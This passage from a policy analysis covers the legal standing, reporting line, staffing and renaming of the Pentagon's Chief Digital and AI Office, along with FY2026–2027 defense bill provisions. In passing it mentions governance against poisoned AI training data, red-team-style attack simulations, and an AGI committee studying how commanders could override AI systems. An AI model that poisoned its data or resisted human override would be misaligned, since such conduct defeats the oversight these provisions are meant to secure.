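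The charter also requires the CDAO to set up and chair a "CDAO Council". This is presumably the Governing Council that Congress had required, though the charter doesn't specify its members or mention its reports to Congress. The CDAO also "informs" the CIO's certification of technology budgets where they involve data, analytics or AI. This gives the CDAO a say in the CIO's strongest budget power, but the CIO still makes the decision.

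The charter strengthened the office in other ways. It repeated Hicks's broad delegation of the Secretary's authority and let the CDAO make department-wide policy through numbered instructions. Those instructions can assign work to other organizations, but the CDAO must first coordinate them across the department and must go through the service secretaries to assign work to the military departments. The CDAO can also classify information up to Top Secret.

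The charter also relied on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 to make the CDAO the department's Chief AI Officer. President Trump revoked that order two months after the charter, but the role didn't necessarily lapse, because the charter refers to "other applicable Presidential policies" as well.

### New duties from Congress

The FY2025 NDAA, which became law in December 2024, added to the Governing Council's duties and called for a roadmap for high-performance computing. A year later Congress amended the roadmap provision so that planning for data centers on military bases would account for their energy needs.

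The FY2026 act, the same one that repealed section 147, had a longer list. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes these provisions, among others:

- Section 1512 requires a policy on the security and governance of all AI systems in the department, covering risks such as poisoned training data.
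- Section 1533 requires a team from across the department to write a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethics.
- Section 1534 requires a task force to build "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which staff can experiment with AI.
- Section 1535 requires an AI Futures Steering Committee.

Congress addressed the last three to the Secretary. The assessment framework overlaps with section 1544(b) of the FY2024 act, under which the CDAO already chooses a framework for testing AI systems. Congress left section 1544(b) in place, so the department has to reconcile the two.

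The CDAO is a member of the Steering Committee but does not lead it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reports that, under the compromise bill, the Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the services' second-ranking officers and four under secretaries, one of them the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who supervises the CDAO.

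The committee covers AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It must propose a policy for adopting and controlling such systems, study what rivals are building, and consider how commanders could override an AI system. The bill set deadlines of April 1, 2026 for creating the committee and January 31, 2027 for the Deputy Secretary's report to Congress.

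### The move to Research and Engineering

Feinberg's memo of August 14, 2025 gave the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO's office. The office announced (CDAO, 2025) that the change took effect immediately and was a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the department to adopt more AI.

DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*, based on a copy of the memo, reports that Feinberg ordered the change to put a single official in charge of AI strategy, development and implementation, and to link research more closely to operational use. He also wanted to settle who would manage and pay for the department's big AI platforms, Advana and the Maven Smart System (software that commanders use to follow a battle and direct forces). A defense official told the outlet that the move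 wouldn't add layers of review.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, disagreed. (Patrick Shanahan, the Deputy Secretary who founded the JAIC, is a different person.) Jack Shanahan argued that moving an office out from under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signals to the force that "This isn't a priority", whatever the intent. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion".

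The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior defense officials reportedly said that the arrangement "impeded its influence". That is some evidence for Shanahan's view, although an office that makes policy might fare differently.

Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the CDAO's office had been able to work "much more quickly" because the department had brought its innovation offices together under its chief technology officer, who is also the under secretary. Mapes was a senior official in the new structure, so his account is not strong evidence. An independent comparison would be more useful, and the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could ask its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), for one.

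### Did the law allow the move?

The best legal argument against the memo is based on the 2021 requirement that the JAIC's director report directly to the Deputy Secretary. The CDAO's office succeeded the JAIC, so while the requirement was in force, it applied to the CDAO. Putting an under secretary between the CDAO and the Deputy Secretary would have violated it.

But unless Hicks extended it and notified the defense committees, the requirement expired at the start of January 2023, more than two and a half years before Feinberg's memo. Section 212 of the FY2023 act, which moved the JAIC director's powers to the designated AI official, doesn't obviously change this. If it carried over the reporting line, it presumably carried over the expiry date too.

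Hicks probably didn't extend the requirement. The charter she approved in 2024 has the CDAO report "directly to the Secretary of Defense", which would be odd if a statute still required the CDAO to report to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service also treats a fixed reporting line for the CDAO as something Congress could impose, and doesn't suggest that one already existed. Neither point is conclusive, because Hicks could have notified the committees without announcing it, but the move was most likely lawful.

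Feinberg's memo did contradict the charter, but a Deputy Secretary can change a directive that an earlier Deputy Secretary approved. Feinberg gave the under secretary 120 days, until December 12, 2025, to recommend updates to the charter.

Under the memo, the office was to keep its "statutory responsibilities", as the law required. The CDAO still heads the Governing Council, even though the under secretary is a member, and the Secretary must still act through the CDAO when checking AI systems under section 1544(b). The under secretary can't reassign either job.

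The under secretary can, however, influence how the CDAO uses optional powers. Under section 1521(a), the CDAO "may" access and control data. If a service objected to handing over its data, the under secretary could tell the CDAO to drop the request, and section 1521(a) would not prevent it. Before the move, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could have given such an order.

Feinberg could not have moved the Defense Innovation Unit in the same way, because section 913 of the FY2024 NDAA gives its director a direct line to the Secretary with no expiry date. The unit also has its own section of Title 10, section 4127, which lists its duties. The same act that contained section 913 gave the CDAO control over data and a council to lead, so Congress could have fixed both reporting lines in it, but it fixed only the unit's.

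### Three people for ten posts

A later GAO report found a different weakness, a staff shortage in one division of the CDAO's office. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026.

GAO published the report on October 14, 2026. It found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete as of April 2026, and that the staff shortage had limited what the CDAO could do about them. GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs and give its Responsible AI Working Council a formal charter.

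The working council, which is separate from the Governing Council, stopped meeting between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in the CDAO's office said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings.

The 2025 move is hard to blame for these problems, which began before it. The working council stopped meeting well before Feinberg's memo and resumed in the month he signed it. According to DefenseScoop, the office had also been losing senior leaders and technical staff before then. GAO's figures don't show whether the move later made hiring harder or easier.

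The shortage shows a limit on what the statutes protect. Section 1544(b) requires a process for finding and fixing AI systems that fail the department's tests, but it doesn't guarantee staff to run it. A Secretary who wanted less oversight of AI could leave posts empty without changing any law or directive.

### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The Pentagon then renamed the CDAO's office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explained that the new term doesn't change existing rules on AI without legislation from Congress. The new term doesn't mark a technical advance either. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical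 systems that exceed human abilities.

The statutes that name the CDAO still apply because an executive order can't rewrite an act of Congress. Sections 1521 and 1544 gave powers and duties to a particular official, and a new job title doesn't change who that official is. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that its programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner", so it is hard to argue that the post Congress had in mind has disappeared. A new name matters even less for sections 238 and 808, because they depend on whom the Secretary designates.

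A real breakup of the office would be harder to deal with. Suppose the department gave data to one official, AI policy to another and contracting to a third. Each could claim to succeed the CDAO for some purposes, and the FY2024 act might not make clear which should lead the Governing Council. Congress or the Secretary would probably have to settle the matter.

The department has also become less open about who works in the office. Its website, formerly AI.mil and now SI.mil, listed only Stanley and Mapes as leaders in late November. Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't confirm who was running the Maven program, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior roles were vacant. The laws on the office require reports and briefings to Congress but don't seem to require a public list of its leaders.

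### What the FY2027 bills would change

In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The AI proposals would mostly give the department more to do, and several would affect the CDAO.

The clearest is section 1512 of a May 2026 draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It is unrelated to section 1512 of the FY2026 act. Under it, the Secretary, acting through the CDAO, would have to create a framework for getting new AI systems onto the department's main AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The 30-day timeline is an objective, so missing it wouldn't by itself break the law.

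To meet that target, the CDAO would standardize the steps for bringing in a vendor's model and build the capacity to test its security, including by simulating attacks. The CDAO would also work with the CIO to speed up approvals, partly by reusing evidence from earlier ones. A registry would track each system's versions, performance and security. Existing testing rules, including those under section 1544, would still apply. The CDAO would also have to measure how long each stage takes.

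Harrigan's amendment would change section 238 itself. It would name the CDAO as leader of the department's AI activities and add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

The new work would include defining tiers of AGI, running war games on AI crises and planning how the government would respond to one. The office would also look for ways to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, perhaps modeled on the rules for nuclear secrets, and judge whether the department should lead a secure, centralized project to build AGI. The CDAO would run a group of analysts tracking China's progress and set up an AI course for every general and admiral. At least half of the technical staff on the AGI work would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience. With three of ten responsible AI posts filled in February, the office could find that hard.

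The drafting is flawed because it divides the new duties between two roles. It assigns some, such as the war games and the study of a centralized project, to the designated senior official, and others, such as the group of analysts, to the CDAO by name. The same person holds both roles under the 2024 charter, but if a Secretary designated somebody else, the AGI work would be split between two officials. The amendment also wouldn't fix the CDAO's reporting line, so the officer could lead all of this work and still report to an under secretary.

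The House draft has two other provisions that bear on the CDAO's position:

| Proposal | Who would get the power or duty | Where it would go in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid deployment of AI models (section 1512) | The CDAO, on the Secretary's behalf | A free-standing provision |
| AGI preparedness (Harrigan) | The CDAO "or such successor official" and the designated AI official | Section 238, a statutory note |
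| Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1501) | An official whom the Secretary chooses | A new section of Title 10, 2224b |
| Certifying research budgets as adequate (section 211) | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Section 133a of Title 10 |

Section 1501 would write an AI program into Title 10 without naming the CDAO as its head. Section 211 would give the CDAO's supervisor a budget power much like the CIO's, covering basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, but the CDAO would still have no such power.

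The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, according to the committee's summary, would put the department's process for reviewing autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into statute, with standards for human judgment and a list of prohibited uses. It would also require a department-wide system for using AI agents and security standards for those agents. The summary's pages on data and AI mention neither the 30-day framework nor the AGI initiative.

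It isn't clear whether either House proposal has survived. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Lee reported that the full House passed a version on July 22. Harrigan submitted the amendment to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may vote on, but that doesn't show the House adopted it. Even a provision that passed the House would have to survive negotiations with the Senate.

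On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that the NDAA had "come together" enough to pass if combined with another bill. He began the procedure for a package combining it with a stopgap to keep the government open after December 11. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that the package depended partly on whether Trump and House Republicans would accept limits on offensive operations against Iran. A new Congress convenes on January 3, and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become Speaker of the House. If the NDAA hasn't passed by then, it will expire and lawmakers will have to reintroduce any proposals they want to keep.
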